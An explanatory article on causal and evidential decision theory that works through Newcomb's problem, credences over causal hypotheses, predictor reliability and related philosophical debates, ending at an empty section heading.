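# Causal decision theory when the causal structure cannot be verified

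## What causal decision theory needs to know

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that it expects, given its own beliefs, to do most to bring about what it wants. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms, David Lewis and other philosophers developed it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about outcomes. The two rules usually agree. For example, studying raises a student's chance of passing an exam, and learning that a student has studied is also good news about the result.

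Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory can recommend different acts when an act is a sign of something valuable but not a cause of it. CDT's recommendation then depends on the agent's beliefs about causes, which the agent may be unable to verify.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

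| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now will change what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is not, $1,000 instead of nothing. This is called the dominance argument, because one act "dominates" another when it does better in every possible state of the world. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would be better. Whatever the friend saw, the signal will be to take both. The agent therefore knows what the advice would be without receiving it, and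 can follow it even if there is no such friend.

The argument for taking one box starts from the fact that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, and nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand. An agent who is 95% confident in the forecast can expect $950,000 from one-boxing (0.95 × $1,000,000) and $51,000 from two-boxing (0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000), and one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff at much lower confidence. Defenders of CDT do not dispute this record, but they reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports, that the case is unusual and rewards irrationality. The textbook chapter gives an everyday version of this reply. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket will not make anyone rich.

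Philosophers have debated the two arguments for more than fifty years without settling which is right. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes Nozick's comments on letters that *Scientific American* readers sent in response to an earlier column. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong when the state of the world depends on the act. A student might argue that she should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, but whether she passes depends on whether she studies. EDT and CDT therefore both allow dominance reasoning only where the states are independent of the act, though they disagree about what independence means. EDT requires that the act not be evidence about the state, while CDT requires that it not influence the state.

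Nozick gives a case meant to show that influence is what counts. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship; the other did not. The son would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about who his father is, but has no effect on it. Lewis makes the same complaint in *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), where he accuses the non-causal theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Nozick cautions, though, that whatever makes the father case easy and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from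 one to the other has to explain why the difference in difficulty doesn't matter.

### The two formulas

Both theories rank acts by expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable they are. In the notation that Cavalcanti (2009) uses in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, lightly adapted, the evidential version is

EU(A) = Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) × u(A, Oⱼ)

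A is an act, the Oⱼ are the possible outcomes, and the utility u(A, Oⱼ) is a number for how much the agent values doing A and getting Oⱼ. P is the agent's credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so P(Oⱼ | A) is the agent's credence in Oⱼ given that the agent does A. Σⱼ means "add up over all the outcomes".

The causal version replaces that conditional credence with something longer:

CEU(A) = Σⱼ [ Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × P(Oⱼ | A, Kᵢ) ] × u(A, Oⱼ)

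The new symbols, Kᵢ, are what Lewis called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete statement of whether and how the outcomes the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. P(Kᵢ) is the agent's credence in Kᵢ before acting, and P(Oⱼ | A, Kᵢ) is the probability of outcome Oⱼ if the agent does A and Kᵢ is true. The quantity in square brackets is the causal probability of the outcome. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024), pictures a dependency hypothesis as a list with one entry for each available act. Each entry states what would happen, or with what chance, if the agent chose that act.

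In the student's exam, three lists cover the serious possibilities: she would pass whether or not she studied (credence 0.2, suppose), she would pass only if she studied (0.7), and she would fail either way (0.1). The causal probability of passing is then 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. The textbook chapter gives utilities for a student with these same chances: 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. The formula gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

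She does not know how her result depends on studying, so she divides her credence among three hypotheses, and CDT averages over them, weighting each by her credence in it. If her credence in failing either way stays at 0.1 and her credence in passing either way rises above 0.3, CDT's recommendation changes from studying to not studying.

Real people cannot keep in mind "complete statements" about everything they care about, so philosophers have looked for ways to make the hypotheses manageable. *Interventionist decision theory* (Stern 2017) keeps Lewis's averaging but builds the hypotheses out of causal models, which represent only the influences that bear on the choice. A short list like the student's is enough here.

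The evidential probability P(Oⱼ | A) can also be expanded over dependency hypotheses, as Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | A) × P(Oⱼ | A, Kᵢ). This differs from the causal formula only in that it weights each hypothesis by the agent's credence in it *given the act*, whereas the causal formula uses the credence the agent had beforehand. If choosing an act is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, the two weights are equal and the theories agree, so a Newcomb-style problem can arise only if the weights differ.

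In Newcomb's problem as usually told, the relevant hypotheses are "the million is in the box whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". Let p be the agent's credence in the first. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, one-boxing has a causal expected utility of 1,000,000p and two-boxing has 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by 1,000 at every value of p, which restates the dominance argument. The agent doesn't need to know what is in the box, because two-boxing is better under either hypothesis.

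Both of those hypotheses make the contents independent of the choice. An agent might also have some credence in a hypothesis on which the choice fixes the contents, perhaps through backward causation, the influence of a later event on an earlier one. As Price and Liu (2018) point out in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, if one-boxing causes the million to be there, CDT recommends one-boxing too. Let c be the credence in that hypothesis. One-boxing gains 999,000 over two-boxing if the hypothesis is true and loses 1,000 if it is false, so one-boxing has the higher causal expected utility if c exceeds one in a thousand. The familiar result that CDT takes both boxes therefore assumes an agent who is very nearly certain that the choice does not affect the contents.

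So CDT requires credences about causes, but not certainty. Its formula takes the credences P(Kᵢ) as inputs and doesn't determine which values are reasonable. In ordinary life, people base these credences mostly on experience and experiment. Even then, they need some justification for treating an act as a causal intervention, and Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask what that justification is in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*. It is harder to say what an agent should do when no evidence fixes the credences.

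### Why an agent may be unable to check

Sometimes the agent could test the causal structure but has not done so. Suppose a man notices that he sleeps badly on days when he drinks coffee in the evening. The coffee may be keeping him awake. Or stress may lead him to drink coffee and also keep him awake, in which case stress is a common cause, a factor that correlates two things by influencing both, although neither causes the other. He could find out by tossing a coin each evening for a couple of months and drinking coffee only on heads, so that stress no longer affected whether he drank it. Until he does, his credences are guesses that he could improve, and he has to decide whether the information is worth the effort.

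Sometimes an agent would change the decision problem by looking at the relevant information. Suppose a woman's brother, who knows her well, writes down which of two cafés she will go to and seals the note. His notes are nearly always right. If she reads the note before setting out, she can go to the other café. If she always read his notes first and wanted to prove him wrong, he could not keep up his record. Cavalcanti makes the same point about Newcomb's problem. The relevant information must stay hidden from the agent who is choosing, though other people may have it, because otherwise nothing would stop the agent from falsifying the prediction. The agent only needs to be able to follow the rule "if I find that I was predicted to do one thing, I do the other", which requires no special freedom of the will. The informed friend in the two-boxing argument avoids this problem only because the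 signal is the same in either case and so carries no information.

CDT and EDT value this kind of ignorance differently. In an exercise in the textbook chapter, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000. An agent who sees the contents will take both boxes regardless, and EDT treats that as strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. With 95% confidence in the forecast, paying and then one-boxing is worth 850,000 and refusing is worth 51,000, so EDT recommends paying. Under CDT, the agent would take both boxes anyway and so has no reason to pay.

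There are also cases in which no observation could help an agent decide between causal hypotheses. Suppose two physicists agree about every reading that a pair of distant instruments will ever give, but one believes that setting the first instrument influences the reading on the second, while the other believes that some earlier event fixed both the settings and the readings. By Bayes' rule, observing E multiplies the ratio of an agent's credences in two hypotheses by P(E | K₁) / P(E | K₂). If the hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, that factor is always 1, so no experiment can change the ratio. Entangled particles, whose measured properties stay correlated at any distance, are a real example. Cavalcanti lists several causal accounts of them that fit the same observations but yield different causal probabilities.

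### Whether to count a cause without evidence

One natural policy is to ignore causal laws for which there is no evidence. A referee of Cavalcanti's article gave the example of a hypothesis that drinking a cup of tea would destroy the universe, which nobody considers when deciding whether to drink tea. If an agent had to include every conceivable law in the average, an absurd law could determine the choice if its imagined stakes were large enough.

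The opposite policy is to give some credence to every live hypothesis, meaning roughly every hypothesis that has something to be said for it. Leaving a hypothesis out amounts to giving it zero credence, which is a lot of confidence to have without evidence, and by Bayes' rule no later observation can raise it. Cavalcanti takes this side about entangled particles, as do Ahmed and Caulton (2014). Their *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* argues that any non-zero credence in certain causal hypotheses creates a problem for CDT. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, deny that the problem is real.

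Cavalcanti answers the tea example partly by saying that the opposite hypothesis, on which *not* drinking the tea destroys the universe, is just as likely and cancels it out. A contributor to the online discussion *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell’s Theorem* objected that nobody knows the two are equally likely, since one probability might be 10⁻³² and the other 10⁻¹⁰. Another replied that an agent who cannot tell which is larger should have equal credence in both anyway. The reply seems right for tea, where nothing favours either hypothesis. It does not apply to a hypothesis supported by a worked-out theory or a striking correlation, because the opposite hypothesis usually has neither. Cavalcanti says that the argument requires non-zero credence only for accounts that there is some reason to believe, not for everything logically possible.

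The first policy has its own difficulty. In the same discussion, one participant complained about agents that treat a causal model as absolutely true without deriving it from evidence. The complaint applies to familiar models as much as to strange ones. Someone who rejects a backward causal law because nothing supports it should be able to say what supports the rule that causes always come first, and in the physicists' case both sides have the same observations. If an agent rejected both physicists' hypotheses for lack of evidence, it would have nothing left to average over. An agent that keeps both must still decide how much weight to give each, and in Newcomb's problem the difference between a weight of one in two thousand and one in five hundred is enough to change the choice.

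## Newcomb's problem with a predictor of uncertain reliability

Suppose an agent is sure that its choice has no influence on what is in the opaque box, but is unsure how reliable the predictor is and has not checked. It could often find out by studying the predictor's record or watching other people play, without learning what is in its own box or interfering with its own choice. Whether this is worth doing depends on which decision theory the agent follows.

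### How good the predictor has to be

Let R be the predictor's reliability, the probability that the prediction is correct given the agent's choice, and assume for now that R is the same for both choices. Under EDT the two acts are worth

One box: 1,000,000 × R

Both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R)

because a two-boxer always gets the $1,000 but gets the million only if the predictor has made a mistake. One-boxing is worth more if 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, which means an R greater than 0.5005. A predictor who tossed a coin would have an R of 0.5. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, works out the case of a predictor who is right 51% of the time. One-boxing is worth 0.51 × $1,000,000 = $510,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.49 × $1,001,000 + 0.51 × $1,000 = $491,000, so EDT recommends one box.

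The predictor's reliability R does not appear in CDT's calculation. As long as the prediction is causally independent of the choice, two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever the agent's credence p that the million is in the opaque box. News about the predictor's record may change p, but it changes p equally for both acts. Lewis (1979) accepts this in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was.

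Nozick expected people to disagree only when the predictor was almost certain to be right. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes at a reliability of 0.6. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that many people would still take one, and points out that a common argument for one-boxing, its better average return, applies as much to a 51% predictor as to a 95% one. At 0.6, the EDT value is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. Someone who one-boxes at 95% because of the better average return therefore needs another reason to two-box at 60%.

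Lewis shows that EDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor's reliability R is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $10,000, the threshold is 0.55.

Koberinski and colleagues describe a version with small sums and no mysterious predictor. A player took a personality test two days ago and now faces an open box containing $50 and a closed box. The tester put $1,000 in the closed box if her answers suggested that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows the tester's record, which supports a credence of 0.6 that the prediction is correct, whichever choice she makes. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.6 × $1,000 = $600, and two-boxing is worth 0.4 × $1,050 + 0.6 × $50 = $450. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the reliability is above 0.525. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because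 giving up the $50 has no effect on whether the closed box contains $1,000.

Real tests may be this accurate. Neal recounts a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. The prizes were 20 and 250 points, and 65% of the participants took the single box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40 people. But even much lower figures could exceed the threshold for those prizes, which is 54%.

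Lewis replaces the predictor with a second prisoner. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other doesn't take his thousand. Neither can affect what the other does. But if a prisoner thinks they are somewhat alike, his own choice is evidence about his partner's, and his partner's choice serves as a rather unreliable prediction of his. EDT and CDT disagree once his credence that they will choose alike exceeds 0.5005. Lewis argues that prisoners' dilemmas are common in real life, in reply to philosophers who had dismissed Newcomb's problem as too unlike real decisions to teach anything.

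### Averaging over possible reliabilities

Suppose the agent has 10% credence that the predictor is right 90% of the time and 90% credence that it tosses a coin. Both EDT values are linear in R, so averaging them over the possible reliabilities gives the same answer as using the average reliability. Here the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, so one-boxing is worth $540,000 and two-boxing $461,000.

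So EDT recommends one box even to an agent who thinks the predictor very likely has no skill. One-boxing is worth $799,000 more than two-boxing if the predictor is skilled and $1,000 less if it is not, so one-boxing is better whenever the agent's credence in the skilled predictor is more than 1 in 800. But the recommendation depends only on the predictor's mean reliability, and possible reliabilities below 0.5 lower that mean. If an agent thought the predictor equally likely to be right 90% of the time and 10% of the time, the mean would be 0.5, and EDT would recommend both boxes.

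On the same figures, finding out whether the predictor is skilled or tosses a coin is worth $900 under EDT, which is very little compared with prizes of this size. If the agent learned that the predictor was skilled, it would still one-box. If it learned that the predictor tossed a coin, which it thinks 90% likely, it would switch to two-boxing and gain $1,000. Under CDT the information is worth nothing, because the agent takes both boxes either way.

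The R in these calculations is the agent's estimate, which may be far from the true value. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that decision theorists call their probabilities subjective but rarely distinguish them formally from objective ones. He adds a variable to the causal model for the agent's beliefs about the world, and defines EDT and CDT as rules for acting on those beliefs. By this definition, the agent with a mean of 0.54 follows EDT correctly when it one-boxes, even if the predictor actually predicts by tossing a coin and one-boxing costs $1,000 on average.

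If the agent's choice is itself evidence about how reliable the predictor is, the agent has to work out the mean of R separately for each choice. Under EDT, the agent then compares the credence that the million is there given one-boxing with the credence that it is there given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher value if the first credence exceeds the second by more than 0.001. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* states the threshold in this form.

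Neal gives an example in which a single reliability figure would mislead. Half of all players use a random device that makes them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one that makes them take one box with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell perfectly which half a player belongs to. It forecasts one box for the 0.8 half and both boxes for the rest, so it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a player who knows she is in the 0.8 half can infer that the predictor forecast one box, which is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Her credence in the million is 1 either way, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, although R is 0.8.

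Neal counts a case as a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing the agent knows changes her probability that the prediction is correct, given her choice. A player facing a predictor that is right 90% of the time might suspect that an unusual trait puts her among the 10% of people it gets wrong. She would find this much harder to believe if the predictor were right 99.99% of the time.

### Levi's objection

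The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a different difficulty in 1975. Someone who says that a predictor is nearly always right may mean only that most of its predictions were correct. That overall rate does not determine the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers or for two-boxers, and EDT needs both figures. Suppose that 1,000 people have played, of whom 900 took both boxes and 100 took one. A predictor that was right about 90% of each group would have been right 900 times, and so would a predictor that always predicted two-boxing.

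| | Always forecasts "both boxes" | Equally good with either choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about the 900 two-boxers | 900 | 810 |
| Correct about the 100 one-boxers | 0 | 90 |
| Correct overall | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| EDT value of one-boxing | $0 | $900,000 |
| EDT value of two-boxing | $1,000 | $101,000 |

An agent who knows only that the predictor is right 90% of the time cannot tell which column applies, so EDT makes no definite recommendation. Levi concluded that the problem as usually described has no determinate solution.

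Neal replies that it is natural to stipulate the predictor's success rate for each choice separately, because those rates measure skill whatever the proportions of one-boxers and two-boxers. One of Neal's own examples shows how poorly the overall success rate measures skill. In a group making up 80% of the population, 5% of people take one box; in the remaining 20%, 55% do. A predictor who forecasts the majority choice in each group correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers, or 87% of people overall. The predictor can make the two rates equal by sometimes forecasting at random, but only at 77% or lower. Yet someone with no skill could correctly predict 85% of this population by always forecasting "both boxes".

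This reply repairs the statement of the problem. *A Solution to the Predictor Paradox* (1976) had already added conditions to deal with Levi's point. But an agent who has heard only the predictor's overall accuracy cannot learn from a stipulation how accurate it was for earlier one-boxers and earlier two-boxers separately. The agent has to find out these two rates, which may differ, and can do so by asking for more of the record. With the unequal rates in Neal's example, one-boxing is worth about $733,000 under EDT and two-boxing about $107,000.

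Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also find the problem underspecified. They argue that the recommendations to take one box and to take both presuppose different probabilistic relations between the choice and the prediction. As Neal reads them, the case for two-boxing requires the choice and the prediction to be statistically independent. Neal objects that the predictor would then have no skill, and that the case for two-boxing doesn't need statistical independence. The prediction can depend statistically on the choice without depending on it causally, and CDT's argument uses only the causal independence.

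### A precise record and an imprecise credence

An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes against either of Levi's two predictors. But CDT's formula, unlike EDT's, requires the agent's unconditional credence p that the million is in the box. Borchert doubts that the agent's evidence justifies any particular value of p.

Borchert calls evidence "unspecific" when it does not justify a precise credence, and borrows an example from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon. A box contains coloured balls, some with red spots. Exactly three of the balls are blue, and one of those has a red spot. Someone takes a ball from the box. Given that it is blue, the credence that it has a red spot should be one third. If its colour is unknown, the evidence does not justify a precise credence, because it does not indicate how many other balls there are or how many of them have spots.

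According to Borchert, Newcomb's problem is similar. A detailed record of 10,000 predictions could justify precise credences that the million is there given one-boxing and given two-boxing, without justifying any precise unconditional credence p that it is there. If the predictor's reliability R is 0.9, p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on how likely the agent is to take one box, and the agent is still deciding whether to do that. Setting p to one half would be arbitrary, since the agent does not have equal evidence on both sides. The record would also give the frequency with which the box was full in the past, but that partly reflects how many of the earlier players were one-boxers. To use this frequency as p, the agent would have to treat its own choice as one more draw from the same population.

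Without a value for p, the agent cannot calculate CDT's expected utilities. One-boxing might be worth anywhere from $100,000 to $900,000. EDT's expected utilities are still $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Borchert concludes that CDT, taken strictly as a rule for maximising expected utility, recommends nothing here, although philosophers developed it largely to justify taking both boxes.

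The dominance argument still works because it does not depend on p. Borchert also offers a version for expected values, Credal Dominance, on which choosing an act is irrational if another act has a higher causal expected utility under every coherent set of credences. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 at every p, so Credal Dominance rules out one-boxing. A defender of CDT can therefore still recommend two-boxing by adding one of these principles to the formula.

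They do not help when no act is best at every credence. Borchert discusses a case that Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published in 2019 as a counterexample to CDT. An agent may take an envelope containing $40, a red box or a blue box. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has put $100 in the blue box if it forecast red, $100 in the red box if it forecast blue, and $50 in each if it forecast the envelope. People who take a box usually get nothing, so the envelope looks sensible. But the boxes together always hold $100, so their causal expected values add up to $100 and at least one of those values is $50 or more. CDT therefore recommends a box over the envelope, given any precise credences.

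Borchert answers that the agent should have no precise credences about the boxes, in which case CDT does not rule out the envelope. At every credence some box is better than the envelope, but neither box is better at all of them, so choosing the envelope need not be irrational. Compare a sure $10 with two gambles, one that pays $11 if a certain state holds and one that pays $11 if it does not. One of the gambles is sure to pay more than $10, yet the $10 is the sensible choice for anyone who is not nearly certain of the state. A defender of CDT could also adopt a rule that compares the lowest expected value each act has across the credences that the evidence allows. That rule can favour the envelope, which is worth $40 at worst, while each box may be worth as little as nothing. Borchert admits that the rule has drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to refuse new information.

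An agent might try to calculate p from its credences about its own choice. If it were 80% sure of taking both boxes and R were 0.9, p would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, opposes assigning probabilities to one's own options while deliberating. Borchert objects only to basing a choice on them. An agent facing the Frustrater would have to reason that it will probably take the red box, so the money is probably in the blue one, so it should take the blue one. Once it accepted this, it would expect to take the blue box and would have the same reason to switch back to red. Borchert reports a reply from the philosopher James Joyce that the agent's reason for choosing blue is its belief about where the money is, not about what it will do.

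That dispute matters for the Frustrater but not for Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better whatever p is. If Borchert is right about the evidence, a follower of CDT still takes both boxes, but does so by dominance reasoning rather than by calculating an expected utility.

### Why the predictor succeeds

If the agent's credence that its choice fixes the contents is above one in a thousand, CDT recommends one-boxing, so dominance no longer supports two-boxing. The agent's evidence may also be too unspecific to support a single credence. If it allows values both above and below one in a thousand, two-boxing is better at some of them and one-boxing at others, so Credal Dominance gives no recommendation.

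A more exact figure for R would not settle the matter, because a predictor might be right 99% of the time because it judges character well or because the choice somehow affects what is in the box. An agent who follows EDT needs only the success rate given each choice. An agent who follows CDT can ignore the success rate if it is sure that its choice does not affect the contents, but otherwise it also needs to know why the predictor succeeds.

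## What a predictor's method tells the chooser about causes

The player's choice causes what is in the opaque box if the predictor fills the box after watching the choice, but not if the predictor goes by the player's age and education. Neal analyses two methods in detail and concludes that CDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor uses group statistics, and one box if the predictor simulates the player's thoughts.

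### Bermúdez's challenge

Many philosophers doubt that any real situation has the structure of Newcomb's problem. In 2018, José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life cases and rejected them all. Neal reports that Bermúdez then challenged anyone who thinks the problem counts against EDT to describe a real case in full and explain convincingly why a rational agent in it would have the required conditional probabilities. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* also argues that such cases are rare, and that changing other parts of the description often removes the conflict between the theories.

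The demand about probabilities is harder to meet. A player knows far more about herself than a predictor with a questionnaire does. If she already knows that she is strongly inclined to take both boxes, taking them may tell her nothing more about the prediction, and EDT will then agree with CDT. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by Arif Ahmed, responds to the worry about realism by arguing that nobody needs to find a real predictor, because anyone who believes that their choice has been predicted faces the problem. But Bermúdez also asks why that belief would be reasonable.

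Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, suggested predicting the player's choice from electrical signals in the brain that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal objects that the player would have less than half a second to think after the predictor filled the box. Any earlier thinking might influence the prediction, and the case for taking both boxes depends on there being no such influence.

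### Prediction from group statistics

Neal's own predictor relies on groups of people differing in almost everything, and so presumably in how often they take one box. It sorts players into sixteen groups by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. It finds out how common one-boxing is in each group and forecasts accordingly, making some forecasts at random so that it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

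The predictor's maximum accuracy depends on how much the groups differ. Neal gives an example with three groups that make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, and whose members take one box 80%, 10% and 70% of the time, respectively. A predictor that must be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers can reach at most 70.7%. In another example, all the one-boxers belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 40% of that group take one box. The predictor can reach 94.1% by predicting one-boxing for nearly everyone in the group, even though most of them take both boxes. Neal made up these proportions to show what is possible, and nobody has measured the real ones.

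With more facts about each player, the predictor can divide players into finer groups. Twenty yes-or-no facts define more than a million groups, too many to survey one by one, but a statistical model with only pairwise interactions needs 231 parameters. The predictor can use such a model to estimate each player's probability of one-boxing, then sort players into a few groups by that estimate.

The predictor has to deceive people to collect its data, because their answers to a hypothetical question don't reliably show what they would do with real money. It tells a sample of people that they are facing a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of, say, 80% accuracy, perhaps bribes others to pose as earlier players, and records what the sample chooses. If those choices don't allow 80% accuracy, it tries again with new people and a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Later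 players then have a true belief about the predictor, supported by true evidence. Neal admits that the process might never settle on a figure above 0.5005, the threshold above which EDT and CDT recommend different choices, but thinks this unlikely. Neal adds that the question of what to do in the case matters as long as the case is easy to imagine.

### How much the players may know

A player who knows enough about the predictor's method to work out the prediction before choosing no longer faces Newcomb's problem. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) defends one-boxing on the grounds that a rational person's decisions should cohere with her other psychological states over time. It describes a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. A philosophy student takes both boxes, to the approval of her classmates, and finds the opaque box empty. The only question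 Cassandra had asked her was whether she studied philosophy. Neal points out that the student could have worked out that the box was empty before she chose, since she knew how philosophy students choose. EDT therefore also recommended taking both boxes.

The case is different if the player does not know which group she belongs to, as may happen if the groups depend on brain volume or gene variants. Even if she knows the size of every group, how often its members take one box and how the predictor treats them, her probability that the prediction is correct will still equal the predictor's overall accuracy, whichever choice she makes.

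Suppose instead that she knows her own group but has no idea how common one-boxing is in any group. If the groups are the same size, knowing her own group makes no difference. If one group contains 80% of people and the other 20%, and the predictor is 70% accurate, her probability that it is right about her should be about 0.72 in the large group and 0.63 in the small one. These figures assume that she starts by treating every possible rate of one-boxing as equally likely. In the worst case Neal tabulates, she knows that she is in the small group and expects one-boxing to be the less common choice, especially in the large group. Her probability that the prediction is correct is then 0.77 if she takes one box and 0.29 if she takes both. Even so, EDT values one-boxing at about $769,000 and two-boxing at about $714,000, so it still favours one-boxing and the two theories still disagree.

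Private knowledge has a similar effect. Neal considers a player who develops a headache while deliberating, which the predictor could not have known about. If 20% of players get such headaches, and she has no idea how they relate to the choice, the probability that a 70% accurate predictor is right about her is about 0.56.

This largely answers Bermúdez's challenge. A player can reasonably treat her choice as evidence about the prediction because she does not know how people like her choose, and her own choice is a small sample of their behaviour. The explanation fails for a player who thinks she is unlike the rest of her group. Neal's predictor can make that belief less likely by not revealing which groups it uses, but cannot rule it out.

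### One prediction for everyone

Neal also describes a simpler, "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which everyone gets the same prediction. The predictor estimates what share of a population, such as the adults of Toronto, would take one box. If the share is above half, the predictor puts the million in every player's opaque box. If the share is below half, the predictor leaves all the opaque boxes empty. The players learn that the share is either 80% or 20%, but not which.

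Suppose a player gives each possibility a credence of 0.5 and considers herself a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, her credence that the share is 80% should rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and if she takes both, her credence that it is 20% should rise to 0.8 in the same way. One-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 under EDT and two-boxing $201,000. CDT recommends both boxes, as usual.

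In the standard problem, one-boxers can point out that they are richer, but they can't in Toronto, because either every player finds a million in the opaque box or none does. Two-boxers therefore always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. When they choose, though, two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich, because both groups take their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

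A defender of EDT could reply by considering many cities. Suppose that 80% of people one-box in half of the cities and 20% in the other half, and that the two halves have equal populations. Four fifths of all one-boxers then live in cities where the boxes are full, so one-boxers receive $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000. Neal discusses a similar arrangement for the prisoner's dilemma and answers that players have no control over which group they belong to. Defenders of EDT do not claim that players have such control, so the two sides disagree about the cities for the same reason they disagree about Newcomb's original case.

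### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal argues for two-boxing against a statistical predictor by imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 80% of the time. It may be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, but the player does not know which. However it works, something in her background influenced both her choice and the earlier choices of similar people, which gave the predictor its data. Her choice influences neither her background nor the data. Neal argues that if she knew the whole causal story, it would be clear to her that she should take both boxes, and that since this holds for every possible story, she should also take both when she does not know which story is true.

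People readily accept this reasoning about a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, a single common cause that is easy to picture. Neal suspects they resist it in Newcomb's problem because the possible common causes are too numerous and obscure to imagine.

The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument about a case where a single gene influences how people choose and the predictor can detect it. He reasoned that the player would take both boxes whichever variant a genetic test revealed, so she should take both without paying for the test. Ahmed rejects the last step because her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box only before the test. She therefore faces different problems before and after it, and may reasonably answer them differently.

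Ahmed's reply also applies to the town. Neal's step from "best on every causal story" to "best when the story is unknown" is the dominance argument again, with causal stories in place of the contents of the box. A follower of EDT who rejected that argument before has no new reason to accept it. Followers of CDT do learn something from the description of the method. If the predictor used only data about earlier people, followers of CDT have good reason to keep their credence below one in a thousand that the choice affects the contents.

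### A player who may be the simulation

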